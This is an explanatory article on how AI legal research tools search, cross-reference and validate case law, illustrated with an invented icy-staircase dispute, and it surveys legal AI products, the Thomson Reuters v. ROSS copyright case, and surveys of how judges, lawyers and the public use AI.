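# AI and case-law research: what people expect, what the tools do, and what resists automation

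## Searching, cross-referencing and validating case law

Case-law research means finding earlier court decisions, reading them, and checking that they still count as law. Lawyers do it to support their arguments, and judges do it to support their rulings. It matters most in common-law countries, such as England and the United States, where a court's decision on a disputed point of law can oblige later courts to decide it the same way. Lawyers call an earlier decision a precedent when it serves as a reason for deciding a later case.

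Publishers such as LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, sell databases for case-law research. Since about 2023 they have added AI systems that answer legal questions in prose and cite cases. Whether such a system can replace the researcher depends on the task, because it may do one part of the research well and another badly.

### An icy staircase

The dispute, the American state and the court decisions in this example are all invented. A tenant named Ortega slips on ice that formed overnight on the outside staircase of a small apartment building. Four households share the staircase. She sues the landlord, who replies that nobody has a duty to clear natural ice. Her lawyer needs to find out whether a landlord in this state must take care to clear natural ice from a staircase that tenants share. The lawyer searches a legal database, and four of the decisions it returns will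 matter.

| Case | Court and year | What happened | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hale* | State supreme court, 1994 | Tenant fell in a shared hallway where the light had been broken for weeks | Tenant |
| *Pruitt* | State court of appeals, 2003 | Tenant slipped on natural ice in a yard rented to that tenant alone | Landlord |
| *Denby* | Supreme court of a neighbouring state, 2011 | Tenant slipped on natural ice on a shared staircase | Tenant |
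| *Sorrel* | State supreme court, 2019 | Customer slipped on natural ice in a shop's parking lot | Customer |

So far she has only candidate decisions. Before she can write a paragraph that a judge can safely rely on, she still has to read each decision for the point the court settled, trace how the decisions cite or contradict one another (cross-referencing), and confirm that each one still has authority.

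### Which decisions the judge must follow

*Denby* matches Ortega's facts better than anything else on the list, but her judge is free to ignore it because it comes from another state. *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, 2025), a guide for law students at Georgetown University, explains that a court must follow only the decisions of higher courts that cover its territory, which are called binding authority. Other decisions are persuasive authority, and their weight depends on how strong their reasoning is.

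Most American states have trial courts at the bottom, appellate courts in the middle and a supreme court at the top. *Hale* and *Sorrel* therefore bind Ortega's judge, and so does *Pruitt* unless something has ended its authority. The federal courts have the same three layers: 94 district courts, 12 regional courts of appeals and the US Supreme Court. A district court in North Carolina must follow the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, while a ruling of the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, can at most persuade it. Within a court of appeals, a decision by the full court (*en banc*) binds the usual three-judge panels. Federal district and appeals courts do not bind state courts, and the US Supreme Court has the last word over state courts only on federal law.

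Appeal courts also follow their own earlier decisions as a rule, and depart from one only for reasons weightier than disagreement.

Little of this shows in the wording of a decision, which is a problem for search software. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hallucination-Free?* that most retrieval systems select documents by how similar their text is, while the rule that applies can change with the place and the period even where the language is similar. Such a system could easily put *Denby* at the top of Ortega's list.

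Civil-law countries, such as France and Germany, use earlier decisions differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describes an arrangement in which lawyers cite earlier cases to the court, but the court may justify its ruling only by other legal materials, such as legislation. An earlier decision is then good evidence of what the law is, without being part of the law. Lawyers in such a system still have reason to search for cases, since these show how judges read the statute. Wayne's statement to students that civil-law courts decide each case without regard for earlier decisions is too simple.

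### What a decision settles

A judgment can be long, but only a small part of it binds anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides a typical common-law judgment into the facts, the legal issue, the reasoning, the ruling on that issue (the holding, or *ratio decidendi*), and the result for the parties. Most cases create no precedent because the parties agree about the law and dispute only the facts.

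Judges seldom mark the holding, so the reader has to construct it and decide how broadly to state it. In one well-known case, a person fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable although the two had no contract. That ruling could cover only drinks, everything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. *Hale* can likewise be read narrowly, as a case about lights in hallways, or broadly, as covering every part of a building that tenants share. Ortega needs the broad reading.

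If the judges in *Hale* had added that a landlord must also deal with ice on the steps, the remark would be dictum, a statement the court did not need for its decision, because *Hale* involved no ice. LawProse's *Acknowledging dictum*, a lesson for legal writers, defines a holding as an appellate court's determination of a point of law "pivotal to its decision" and everything else in the opinion as dictum. Dictum is not binding, but it may be the best available sign of how the court would decide a case like Ortega's. The boundary between holding and dictum is also blurred. Holbrook, in *Holding or Dicta?*, quotes the legal scholar Andrew Michaels, who sees a spectrum in which statements constrain later courts more when they closely fit the facts of the case and come nearer to dictum as they become more general.

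*Pruitt* hurts Ortega's case, so her lawyer will try to distinguish it, which means persuading the judge not to apply it because the new case differs in a legally important way. The yard in *Pruitt* was part of one tenant's lease, whereas the landlord controls the shared staircase in Ortega's case. A court that accepts this distinction may state a narrower rule than the *Pruitt* court did, but that rule must still produce the same result in *Pruitt*. For example, the court could say that a landlord need not clear natural ice from ground that one tenant alone controls. The landlord in *Pruitt* would still win under this rule, so the decision would keep its authority for private yards.

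### Whether a decision is still good law

A decision is good law until a later decision or statute removes its authority. A higher court can reverse it by undoing the judgment on appeal in the same case, or a court with the power to do so can overrule it by rejecting it as precedent in a later, separate case.

On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court reversed a lower-court judgment and overruled a precedent, *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). A statute let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a regulatory agency, only for causes such as neglect of duty. *Humphrey's* had upheld that restriction, distinguishing a 1926 decision, *Myers*, on the ground that the FTC did not exercise executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes how, from the 1980s,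 the Court cast doubt on *Humphrey's* in dicta and narrowed its reach but left it formally in place. The lower courts therefore sided with Rebecca Slaughter, a dismissed commissioner, and the court of appeals called the old precedent "controlling and directly on point". On the day the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's*, it also upheld similar protections for governors of the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook*, so a researcher who learns only that *Humphrey's* is overruled does not know how far the new rule reaches.

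In *Slaughter* the Court used the word "overruled". But the Court sometimes overturns a precedent without expressly calling the earlier decision invalid, as the legal scholar Adam Feldman explained to Rascoe (2026) in *How the Supreme Court has quietly overturned precedent*. Similarly, in the invented *Sorrel*, the state supreme court rejected the idea that nobody is liable for natural ice, on which *Pruitt* rested, without mentioning *Pruitt*. It is now arguable whether *Pruitt* is still good law, but a researcher searching for "overruled" would not find that out.

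The US Supreme Court rarely overturns its own decisions openly. Hennen (2026), in *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?*, counted 21 cases that overturned an older ruling among the 1,471 the Court decided in its 2005–2024 terms, or 1.4%. Reversal by a higher court is more common. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), a paper on a search tool for lawyers who represent defendants too poor to pay, cites an estimate that higher courts later reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. The tool's designers decided against searching all state and federal case law because results that didn't show which cases still stood seemed too unreliable for practical use. Instead, they searched old briefs and internal documents, some of which contained alerts about overturned cases.

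Lawyers usually make this check with a citator, a service that lists the later decisions citing a case and labels how each one treated it. The leading American citators are Shepard's on LexisNexis, KeyCite on Westlaw and BCite on Bloomberg Law. Legal editors at these companies read the later decisions and assign the labels, though they sometimes make mistakes. Coloured flags warn the user of negative treatment, which is a broad category. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) assembled 239 pairs of a precedent and a later decision citing it, from cases that citators had flagged as negative. "Distinguished" fitted 132 of the pairs and "overruled" only six, with 18 more in which the later court recognised an overruling by another decision. A flag most often means that a later court found its own facts different, so the lawyer has to read the later decision to learn whether that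 matters for her case.

Ortega's lawyer can now write her paragraph:

> A landlord must take reasonable care of the parts of a building that tenants share (*Hale*). *Pruitt* does not prevent liability here because the ice in that case lay in a yard that only one tenant controlled. Our supreme court has also since rejected the view that nobody is liable for natural ice (*Sorrel*). A neighbouring court has held a landlord liable on similar facts (*Denby*).

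### Two meanings of validation

For Demir and Canbaz, validating a judicial decision means confirming that a past decision still has authority. The phrase can also mean checking whether a judge's ruling is right, or at least consistent with earlier rulings. The first check, the kind done with a citator, requires the later history of one case, while the second requires comparing a ruling, perhaps one still in draft, with all the precedents that govern it.

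Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, work on the comparison. They want a formal way to verify software that predicts how a court will decide, and they ask whether a predicted outcome is consistent with binding precedent. Their opening example concerns trade secrets:

- Case 1: the product was open to reverse engineering and the plaintiff had told outsiders the secret, but the plaintiff had also taken security measures. The plaintiff won.
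- Case 2: the product was open to reverse engineering, the plaintiff had taken security measures, and the defendant had obtained the secret by deceit. The defendant won.

A new case then combines all four facts. It resembles Case 1 with deceit added, which strengthens the plaintiff's position, so the plaintiff should win. It also resembles Case 2 with a disclosure to outsiders added, which strengthens the defendant's position, so the defendant should win. Comparing the facts cannot break this tie, so Di Florio and colleagues turn to the court system of England and Wales. They exclude county court decisions, which bind nobody, and decisions overruled by a court with the power to do so. If a conflict remains, the more recent decision of the higher court should prevail.

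A ruling can be consistent with precedent and still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that common-law courts must follow a binding precedent even if the earlier court got the law wrong. The precedent binds them until a court with the power to overrule it does so. The district court's ruling for Slaughter would have passed any sound test of consistency with precedent when it was issued, but the Supreme Court reversed it.

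### Recall, precision and the missing case

Researchers measure a search by its recall, the share of the relevant cases that it finds, and its precision, the share of the found cases that are relevant. Suppose the database holds ten decisions relevant to Ortega's question, and a search returns twenty decisions, eight of them relevant. Recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and precision is 8 out of 20, or 40%. A stricter search might return only five decisions, all relevant, which would raise precision to 100% but lower recall to 50%.

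The lawyer notices the time, perhaps an hour, that she spends on the twelve irrelevant decisions in the broad search, but she cannot see the two decisions that the search missed. These may only repeat *Hale*, but if one of them is *Pruitt*, her brief will not answer the strongest case against her. The landlord's lawyer will then cite it, and the judge will have to deal with a binding decision that her brief never mentioned. The landlord's lawyer runs the opposite risk of building a defence on *Pruitt* without having seen *Sorrel*. Demir and Canbaz call reliance on a case that is no longer good law a potentially critical error that can lead to an unfavourable judgment and professional repercussions.

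Neither number reflects this, because both count every case equally. For Ortega, a search that finds nine of the ten decisions but omits *Pruitt* is worse than one that finds six, including *Pruitt*. Low precision also does more harm when a language model rather than a lawyer reads the results. Magesh and colleagues cite experiments in which documents that only seemed relevant made a model's answers worse.

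### Fabricated and misgrounded citations

A person or program can also introduce errors when writing up the result. A citation may be fabricated, meaning that the case or quotation does not exist, or misgrounded, meaning that the source is real but does not support the claim.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) collects examples of both from American court filings. In a federal case in Nevada, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist. In Pennsylvania, a defendant's lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real 2007 decision, for the point that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement, but the decision contains nothing of the kind.

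Other errors combine real and false details. One lawyer gave a case name with a Westlaw number that belongs to a different case. A plaintiff attributed a fabricated sentence to *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court decision. A citation may also name the right case but the wrong page. Looking up the reference is enough to expose *Graham v. Nyquist*, but somebody has to read *Blackwell* and work out what it settled to expose its misuse.

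People call many of these errors hallucinations when an AI system makes them, but studies define the word differently. Magesh and colleagues count any answer that contains false information or wrongly asserts that a source supports a statement. In their study of chatbots, Liu and colleagues count only citations that match no real case or pair a reference with the wrong case name, so their method would find fewer hallucinations in the same set of answers. They describe their result as a lower bound.

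An AI tool can cite a real case for what it held and still misstate the law, because the case has since been overruled. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis's research assistant, about abortion law, it gave the "undue burden" standard of *Casey* as current, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022, in *Dobbs*. A reader could not learn this from the text of *Casey* itself.

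## How current AI legal research tools work

A chatbot without access to a legal database answers from what it learned in training. If Ortega's lawyer asks one about the icy staircase, it may write a confident answer based on a case that no court ever decided, because nothing requires it to look the case up. Legal research tools add that step by fetching passages from a collection of court decisions, which a language model then uses to write the answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Makers keep many details of their systems private, but the usual steps are well known.

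### From question to cited answer

Suppose the lawyer types "Does a landlord have to clear ice from the stairs?" A language model rewrites this as one or more searches, such as "landlord duty natural accumulation ice common stairway", and sets a filter for her state. American judges use phrases like "natural accumulation" and "common stairway", so the rewritten searches often find cases that a search using her own words would have missed. But they can also miss relevant cases. *Hale*, the state supreme court's decision about the broken light in a shared hallway, isn't about ice, so it may not appear in the results if every rewritten search contains that word. A wrong filter is worse because it can exclude all of a court's decisions. A tool that searches only once cannot recover from either mistake, because all its later steps work on what the search returned.

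AI legal research tools usually combine two search methods. Keyword search looks for the words in the query and gives rare words more weight than common ones. It is dependable for statute numbers and fixed legal phrases, but a search for "icy stairs" misses an opinion that says "frozen steps". Embedding search can find that opinion. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text. Engineers train the model to give texts with similar meanings similar lists, even when the wording differs. The tool's makers split every opinion into passages and compute an embedding for each in advance. When a user asks a question, the software computes an embedding for it and looks for the passages with the closest embeddings.

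A real embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and usually nobody can say what any one of them stands for, but two invented numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the first number measures how much a text concerns ice, and the second measures how much it concerns the shared parts of a building. The lawyer's rewritten question gets 0.80 for ice and 0.60 for shared parts. To compare it with a case, the software multiplies the two ice numbers, multiplies the two shared-parts numbers and adds the results. *Sorrel*, which has 0.96 for ice and 0.28 for shared parts, scores 0.80 × 0.96 + 0.60 × 0.28, or about 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match.

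| Case | Ice | Shared parts of a building | Closeness to the question | Binding on Ortega's judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Denby* | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 | No |
| *Sorrel* | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.94 | Yes |
| *Pruitt* | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | Yes, unless *Sorrel* ended its authority |
| *Hale* | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | Yes |

The calculation does not take courts or dates into account. *Denby* ranks first although the judge is free to ignore it, and a tool that kept only the top three cases would drop *Hale*, the starting point of Ortega's whole argument.

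This search has to cover millions of passages within seconds, so it compares only lists of numbers. A slower model, the reranker, then compares the text of each of the best hundred or so with the question and reorders them. If the designers give it the court and date of each decision, it can also move binding decisions up. A good reranker could lift *Hale* from the bottom of the list to the top, but it cannot add a case that the search left out.

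Few companies have had to explain publicly how they trained software to rank passages, but ROSS Intelligence, a legal research start-up that closed in 2021, did because Thomson Reuters sued it. The appeals court opinion *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes a search engine that took questions in plain language and returned excerpts from about ten million judicial opinions, without writing any text of its own. A contractor wrote some 25,000 memos to train it. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, each labeled by how well it answered the question: "great" for completely, "good" for mostly, "topical" for only somewhat, and "irrelevant". The program learned from these examples which passages suit which questions. The labels graded only how well a passage answered the question, so a passage from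 an overruled case could still be rated "great".

After the ranking, the tool sends the best passages, perhaps ten or twenty, to the language model that writes the answer. A passage can mislead when read out of context. The judges in *Sorrel* must have set out the shop's argument before they rejected it, so their opinion may well contain a paragraph explaining that nobody has a duty to clear natural ice. A sentence like that could also come from a dissent. A model that receives only the paragraph is unlikely to identify it as a rejected argument or a dissent, and the mistake will remain unless somebody opens the opinion.

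The writing model can still make mistakes when it is given good material. It may state a holding too broadly, merge the rules of two courts into one that neither adopted, or fill a gap from its training. The software links each claim to the passage it came from so that readers can spot such errors, and some systems also check whether the passage supports the claim. A database lookup catches fabricated cases, but a model that checks whether real cases support the claims citing them can also misread a passage.

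Checking links won't reveal that *Hale* is missing or that *Pruitt* may have lost its authority. Checking *Pruitt*'s authority requires a citator, which may still show no flag because *Sorrel* never mentions *Pruitt*.

### What changes with an agent

An agent is a language model that chooses its own next step. It can search, open a document, follow a citation, search again, or stop and write. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026) contrasts handing an agent a series of connected legal tasks with "just a prompt here and there".

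Suppose the agent's first search returns *Denby*, *Sorrel* and *Pruitt*. It reads all of *Sorrel* and finds that the court rejected the argument about natural ice. *Sorrel* also cites *Hale*, which the search had missed, on the duty to maintain shared areas. The agent reads *Hale* and adds shared hallways and entrances to its plan. It then lists the decisions that cite *Pruitt* and finds a trial judge who doubted in 2022 that *Pruitt* was still good law after *Sorrel*. The agent has now corrected two errors that would have remained after a single pass, a missing case and a passage taken out of context. It has also found a reason to question *Pruitt* that no flag had shown.

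All of this depended on a trail of citations. Had *Sorrel* not cited *Hale*, the agent would have needed luck or a better search.

When an agent searches repeatedly, an early mistake can also misdirect its later searches. An agent that reads *Pruitt* first and concludes that landlords are never liable for natural ice may limit its remaining searches to ice that is not natural, such as ice from a leaking gutter. The lawyer would then receive a memo with accurate citations that answers a question she did not ask.

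An AI research agent also has to decide when to stop searching. Dahlberg (2026), in *Grounded Legal Research in ChatGPT*, suggests that lawyers ask an AI assistant to find and summarise every circuit split on a doctrine, meaning every disagreement about it between the federal courts of appeals. Finding every split is hard because the agent has no complete list to compare its results with. It can stop when new searches return only cases it has already seen, but that may mean only that its searches are similar to one another.

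### What each product searches and checks

CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters's assistant, searches the company's own collections, including Westlaw with its KeyCite flags. In August 2026 the company added its own language model, Thomson. Since October CoCounsel has also had a Multinational Profile, which draws on material from more than 100 countries and territories. According to *New CoCounsel capability puts global research into one place* (Neilson, 2026), lawyers can use the profile to compare legal requirements, trace each finding to its source and identify the issues that need advice from a lawyer in the country concerned.

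LexisNexis expanded its competing product, Lexis+ with Protégé, on October 27. The Legal Wire's *What's behind the Lexis+ with Protégé expansion* (2026) reports that one prompt box now covers its legal content, analytics, news, dockets (the courts' lists of what the parties have filed), a firm's own documents and verification. Protégé also has a general mode that draws on the open web, where the risk of a false citation is greater. Xira describes a Shepard's Citation Agent that checks the legal sources in those answers. The lawyer still has to read the later decisions behind a Shepard's flag and consider whether the answer missed a better case.

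Harvey, an AI company that sells mainly to law firms and corporate legal departments, has no long-established collection of law reports of its own. LexisNexis agreed in 2025 to supply it with American case law and Shepard's citations. *Harvey and PacerPro Announce Partnership To Connect Docket Data* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that, through the court data company PacerPro, a firm's litigators can also use Harvey to search the filings from all the firm's past and current cases. A firm that has defended landlords for twenty years would find its old arguments about ice there, but a lawyer would have to work out whether they still hold after *Sorrel*.

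Between May and October 2026, four of the largest AI companies released their own legal products. Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, finds them essentially alike. Each combines skills or agents for legal tasks with connectors to the specialist products lawyers already use. Many of the connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets an AI assistant send requests to outside software and receive the results.

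Anthropic's Claude for Legal came first, in May, with more than 20 connectors and 12 plugins for specific practice areas. LawSites' *Two Legal Research Providers Launch MCP Integrations with Claude* (2026) describes links to the databases of Thomson Reuters and the nonprofit Free Law Project, which runs CourtListener, a free collection of court records. Through CourtListener, Claude can search opinions, federal court filings, transcripts of oral arguments and data on judges. O'Diah (2026), in *AI Tools and Assistants such as Claude Can Now Connect to CourtListener*, adds that users can ask it for a research memo or have it verify citations. The user chooses which database to connect, and that choice limits the quality of the answer. People without a lawyer can also use the free connection, which LawSites' *On LawNext Legal Research for Everyone Inside the CourtListener Claude Partnership*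 (2026) describes as potentially the more important part of the launch. These users have the most to gain from it but are the least able to tell a holding from dictum in the answers they get.

Google's Gemini Enterprise for Legal followed in August. Free Law Project says the tool can also access CourtListener's case law and federal filings. For American cases, it can therefore search and check much the same material as Claude, and the lawyer still has to do the same reading.

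Microsoft's Copilot for Legal, from October, is mainly a tool for contracts. Its skills review agreements, propose changes in Word and track deadlines. Microsoft says it can also draft from "approved precedents", meaning a firm's model documents, not court decisions. A research skill compares materials and finds gaps in them, but the case law and the citator have to come from a partner's plugin, such as Bloomberg Law's. Without a research plugin, a lawyer must do case research elsewhere.

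OpenAI's Astra for Law, launched on September 17, has the most explicitly described search. It combines an existing model, GPT-6 Astra, with a legal search index and instructions for legal analysis. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* that the index contains more than 230 million web addresses, with new sources added every day. It covers American statutes, regulations, court rules, administrative agency decisions and case law, which comes from CourtListener. The index seems to matter, since in OpenAI's own test the same model did clearly better with it than with ordinary web search.

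At first only selected firms could use Astra for Law. On November 17, OpenAI introduced an updated version and let all customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, its service for large organisations, request access (OpenAI, *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence*, 2026). Other companies can also build on it, including Harvey and its Swedish competitor Legora (OpenAI, *Introducing Astra for Law*, 2026). An answer in Harvey may therefore come from OpenAI's model and Free Law Project's copy of an opinion, and the lawyer reading it may not know where a mistake came from. She still needs a publisher's citator to get a legal editor's judgment on how later courts have treated *Pruitt*.

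### Who owns the material

Claude, Gemini and Astra can all draw on CourtListener because nobody owns the text of an American judicial opinion. Anyone may copy it and train software on it. Free Law Project's *Legal Data Resources* says the collection has more than nine million decisions from over 2,000 courts, including more than 99% of precedential case law published in the United States. That should be enough to find *Hale*. Users of other products often cannot estimate whether a given case is likely to be included. LLRX's *Is Better Case Law Data Fueling a Legal Research Boom?* noted that most of the research products it covered did not disclose exactly where their cases came from.

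Free text can still be expensive to collect and keep current. In 2017 ROSS paid the company Casemaker $900,000 for its database of cases and agreed to pay another $50,000 a year for new decisions. *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that ROSS shut down in January 2021 and its supply of cases stopped the same day. After a series of mergers, Casemaker's data now belongs to Clio, a legal software company. In June 2026 a founder of ROSS wrote to Clio that he was restarting the business and wanted the updates again. ROSS argues that the two sides had only paused the contract, and that it runs until 2029. Clio replies that ROSS stopped paying in 2020 and then said nothing for more than five years. On October 22 Clio asked a federal court to rule that it owes ROSS no further cases. ROSS can keep the cases it already has, but they end in January 2021, so they include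 *Casey* but not *Dobbs*, which overruled it.

The publishers do own their editors' work. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in an opinion. They keep each one to 800 characters where possible, generally follow the court's own language, and link it to the passage it summarises. The Key Number System then arranges the cases by topic. Headnotes are close to ideal for training search software because each one pairs a statement of law with the matching passage. Thomson Reuters used its headnotes to train its own AI search function.

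Writers at ROSS's contractor also used Westlaw's headnotes, turning thousands of them into questions for their memos. The passages they labelled "great" were most often the ones that Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. Thomson Reuters sued for copyright infringement in 2020. To decide what ROSS had copied, the district court compared each of 2,830 headnotes with the corresponding memo question and judicial opinion. For 2,243 of them, it found the question so close to the headnote, and so far from the judge's own words, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

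On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit Court of Appeals affirmed that ruling. It held that the headnotes are original enough for copyright and that ROSS's copying was not fair use, the exception that permits some copying without a licence. Judge Montgomery-Reeves stressed that ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

The decision leaves judicial opinions free for anyone to use, and Thomson Reuters claims no copyright in them. It does not settle whether the Key Number System is original, because ROSS never raised the point in its briefs. Neither question before the court concerned citator labels such as KeyCite's. ROSS's engine only returned excerpts, so a company that trained a chatbot on headnotes could argue that its case is different. But if it sold the chatbot to lawyers as a substitute for Westlaw, it would face the same objection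 about competition. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania and is persuasive authority elsewhere.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misunderstood merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. The objection has some force for headnotes, because there are a limited number of ways to state a court's decision in one sentence, and fewer if the editor is supposed to follow the court's language.

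In October, ROSS asked for time until November 3 to seek a rehearing, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). It has since urged the full court to reconsider, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*).

As long as the ruling stands, a competitor that wants such editorial material has to license it or make its own. Free Law Project (2025) was working on an open-source citator in September 2025. Legora is planning an "AI-native" citator and hiring a team of attorney-editors for it, according to Law360's *Legora Plans 'Full Ontology Of Law And AI-Native Citator'*.

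## What the public, lawyers and judges expect: surveys

Surveys about AI and the law often mix together four different things: expecting AI to do legal research, using it, trusting what it finds, and accepting judges using it. A lawyer could use an AI tool every day and still check every case it cites. She might also object if a judge used the same tool to decide her client's claim.

No published poll seems to have covered whether AI can find the right precedents, trace how they cite one another or tell which are still good law. The closest survey questions refer to "legal research" without defining it. A judge who reports using AI for legal research may have asked ChatGPT to outline an unfamiliar subject or used Westlaw to search for every decision on natural ice.

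### What each group expects

A majority of American registered voters thought AI would do the courts more harm than good, according to a poll in the National Center for State Courts' *State of the State Courts* (2025). The firm GBAO Strategies surveyed 1,000 voters online on November 12–16, 2025, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The Center is a nonprofit that helps courts adopt AI, so it had no reason to want this result.

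Eleven months earlier, the same firm had asked another 1,000 registered voters a different question, and their answers were much more favorable. In the National Center for State Courts' *State of the State Courts 2024* (2024), 71% said their state's courts should use AI to explain legal jargon. Support was 64% each for translating documents and transcribing hearings, and 63% for a chatbot that answers common questions.

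These two polls used different questions, so they do not show that opinion collapsed within a year. The 2024 question opened with the statement that some courts were considering AI "to increase their efficiency", and then listed four modest tasks, none of them legal research. The 2025 question was about AI's effect on the courts as a whole, and a voter who wants court forms in Spanish may still fear forged evidence.

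People who work in courts are more hopeful. *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), a survey by the Thomson Reuters Institute and the National Center for State Courts, required 116 state and local court professionals to choose whether AI would help or hurt state courts. Of these, 56% said it would help and 44% said it would hurt. The judges and law clerks among them expected AI to save them just over two hours a week this year and eight within five years.

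A survey that forces a choice hides the respondents who have no firm view. In a December 2025 survey of federal judges that offered a neutral answer, about 44% were optimistic about AI's potential for the judiciary, 42% were concerned and 15% were neutral, according to LawNext, a legal technology news site. If the neutral judges had been made to choose and had split evenly, the optimists would have led by roughly 51% to 49%. Both surveys had so few respondents that this result is not clearly different from the state courts' 56% to 44%.

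Law360's *The 2026 AI Survey*, published on March 31, 2026, is the closest thing to a forecast of replacement from lawyers. Both junior and senior lawyers said AI could take over work that junior lawyers usually do. Case-law research is a large part of that work, but so are summarising documents and drafting letters, and the survey's summary does not separate these tasks.

### How many use it for research

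The best figures on judges come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed a random sample of federal judges. The researchers compiled a list of 1,738 active judges with the New York City Bar Association. They selected 502, taking the same share of each group (bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges), and emailed them a questionnaire on December 2, 2025. By December 19, 112 had replied.

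The first question covered how often the judges used each of twelve products in their judicial work, including ChatGPT, Westlaw's AI research and Protégé. Over 60% had used at least one, but only 22.4% used any of them weekly or daily. Westlaw's AI research was the most popular product, used by about 38% of the judges, compared with 29% for ChatGPT. When asked about tasks, 30% said they used AI for legal research, about twice as many as used it to review documents. Nearly 40% said that other people in their chambers, such as law clerks, used it for research.

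A few judges described how they use AI. One uses it only for broad, open-ended questions, to be pointed towards the right authority or precedent. Another consults it like a treatise before starting the main research. A third listed WestCheck, a program that verifies citations. The judges gave these answers before Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI released their legal products, so use has probably grown since.

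The 390 judges who did not reply are a bigger problem than the sample size. Jaitley and colleagues calculate a margin of error of 9 points, but that covers only random sampling error. If the judges who did not reply were half as likely to have used AI as those who did, the true share among all 502 would be about 38%, not 62%, and the finding that most judges have used AI would be wrong. The survey could also understate AI use, since judges who use it may prefer not to discuss it. Only six appeals judges answered, too few to support any conclusion about appeals judges, whose rulings bind the federal trial courts.

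Wording also changed the result. On the first question, 38.4% of the judges answered "never" for every product. Two questions later, 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work". Fifteen judges contradicted themselves, three of them after reporting weekly use. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges overlooked something or used AI too seldom to count it. Some may also not have thought of a feature inside Westlaw as AI, because the questionnaire did not define the term.

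State judges may use AI for research more than federal judges do. In the Thomson Reuters Institute survey, about half of the judges and law clerks said they used AI for research. But the 116 respondents also included administrators and IT staff, so the figure comes from only part of a small group, and it combines judges with the clerks who do much of their research. The institute also has an interest in the outcome, because it belongs to the company that sells Westlaw and CoCounsel, and the institute urges courts in its report to stop planning for AI and start using it.

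In the institute's own surveys, answers about AI use differ greatly depending on whether the question is about a person or an institution. LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025) covers the previous edition, which surveyed 443 judges and court professionals in March and April 2025. Only 17% said their court was using generative AI. In 2026, slightly more than 10% said their court had built AI tools into its operations. Although this share was lower, an overwhelming majority of the same respondents used AI in their own work, mostly through public services such as ChatGPT. Many court employees evidently use AI that their court has not provided.

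The choice of respondents can also determine a survey's result. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that every judge in a study by the National Center for State Courts was using generative AI, but these judges had been chosen as early adopters. They found it most useful for administrative work, such as planning training events and drafting speeches.

Lawyers in private practice report the heaviest use. According to Law360, 70% of lawyers at law firms use AI at work at least once a week, a sharp rise from 2025. The summary also reports "double-digit growth" in the share using it for legal research, which could mean at least ten percentage points or at least ten percent. The 70% covers every use of AI, including letters and summaries. Law360 gives no sample size, response rate or question wording with these results, and it belongs to LexisNexis, which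 sells the AI tool Protégé. The increase is believable, but the exact level deserves much less confidence than the figures for federal judges.

Vendors' surveys can include leading questions. Everlaw, which sells software for searching evidence, reports in *88% of Legal Aid Professionals See AI as Key* that 74% of legal aid organisations already use AI. It also reports that 90% of respondents thought using AI "to its full potential" would let them serve more clients. That wording is hard to disagree with because it assumes the tool works as well as it possibly could.

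Members of the public use AI for legal problems much less often, and for different purposes. JUSTICE, a British legal charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people in the UK between December 2025 and January 2026. They published the results in September in JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026). Of the 1,428 people who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for "help, information, or advice" about it.

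JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes 77 people who shared their chatbot conversations. They asked about faulty goods, tenancy deposits and dismissals. They wanted letters drafted, legal language put into plain words, and sometimes reassurance. One person, contacted by a bailiff about council tax, asked for a script to read out on the phone. Correct answers to such questions may depend on case law, but people rarely ask a chatbot for a precedent.

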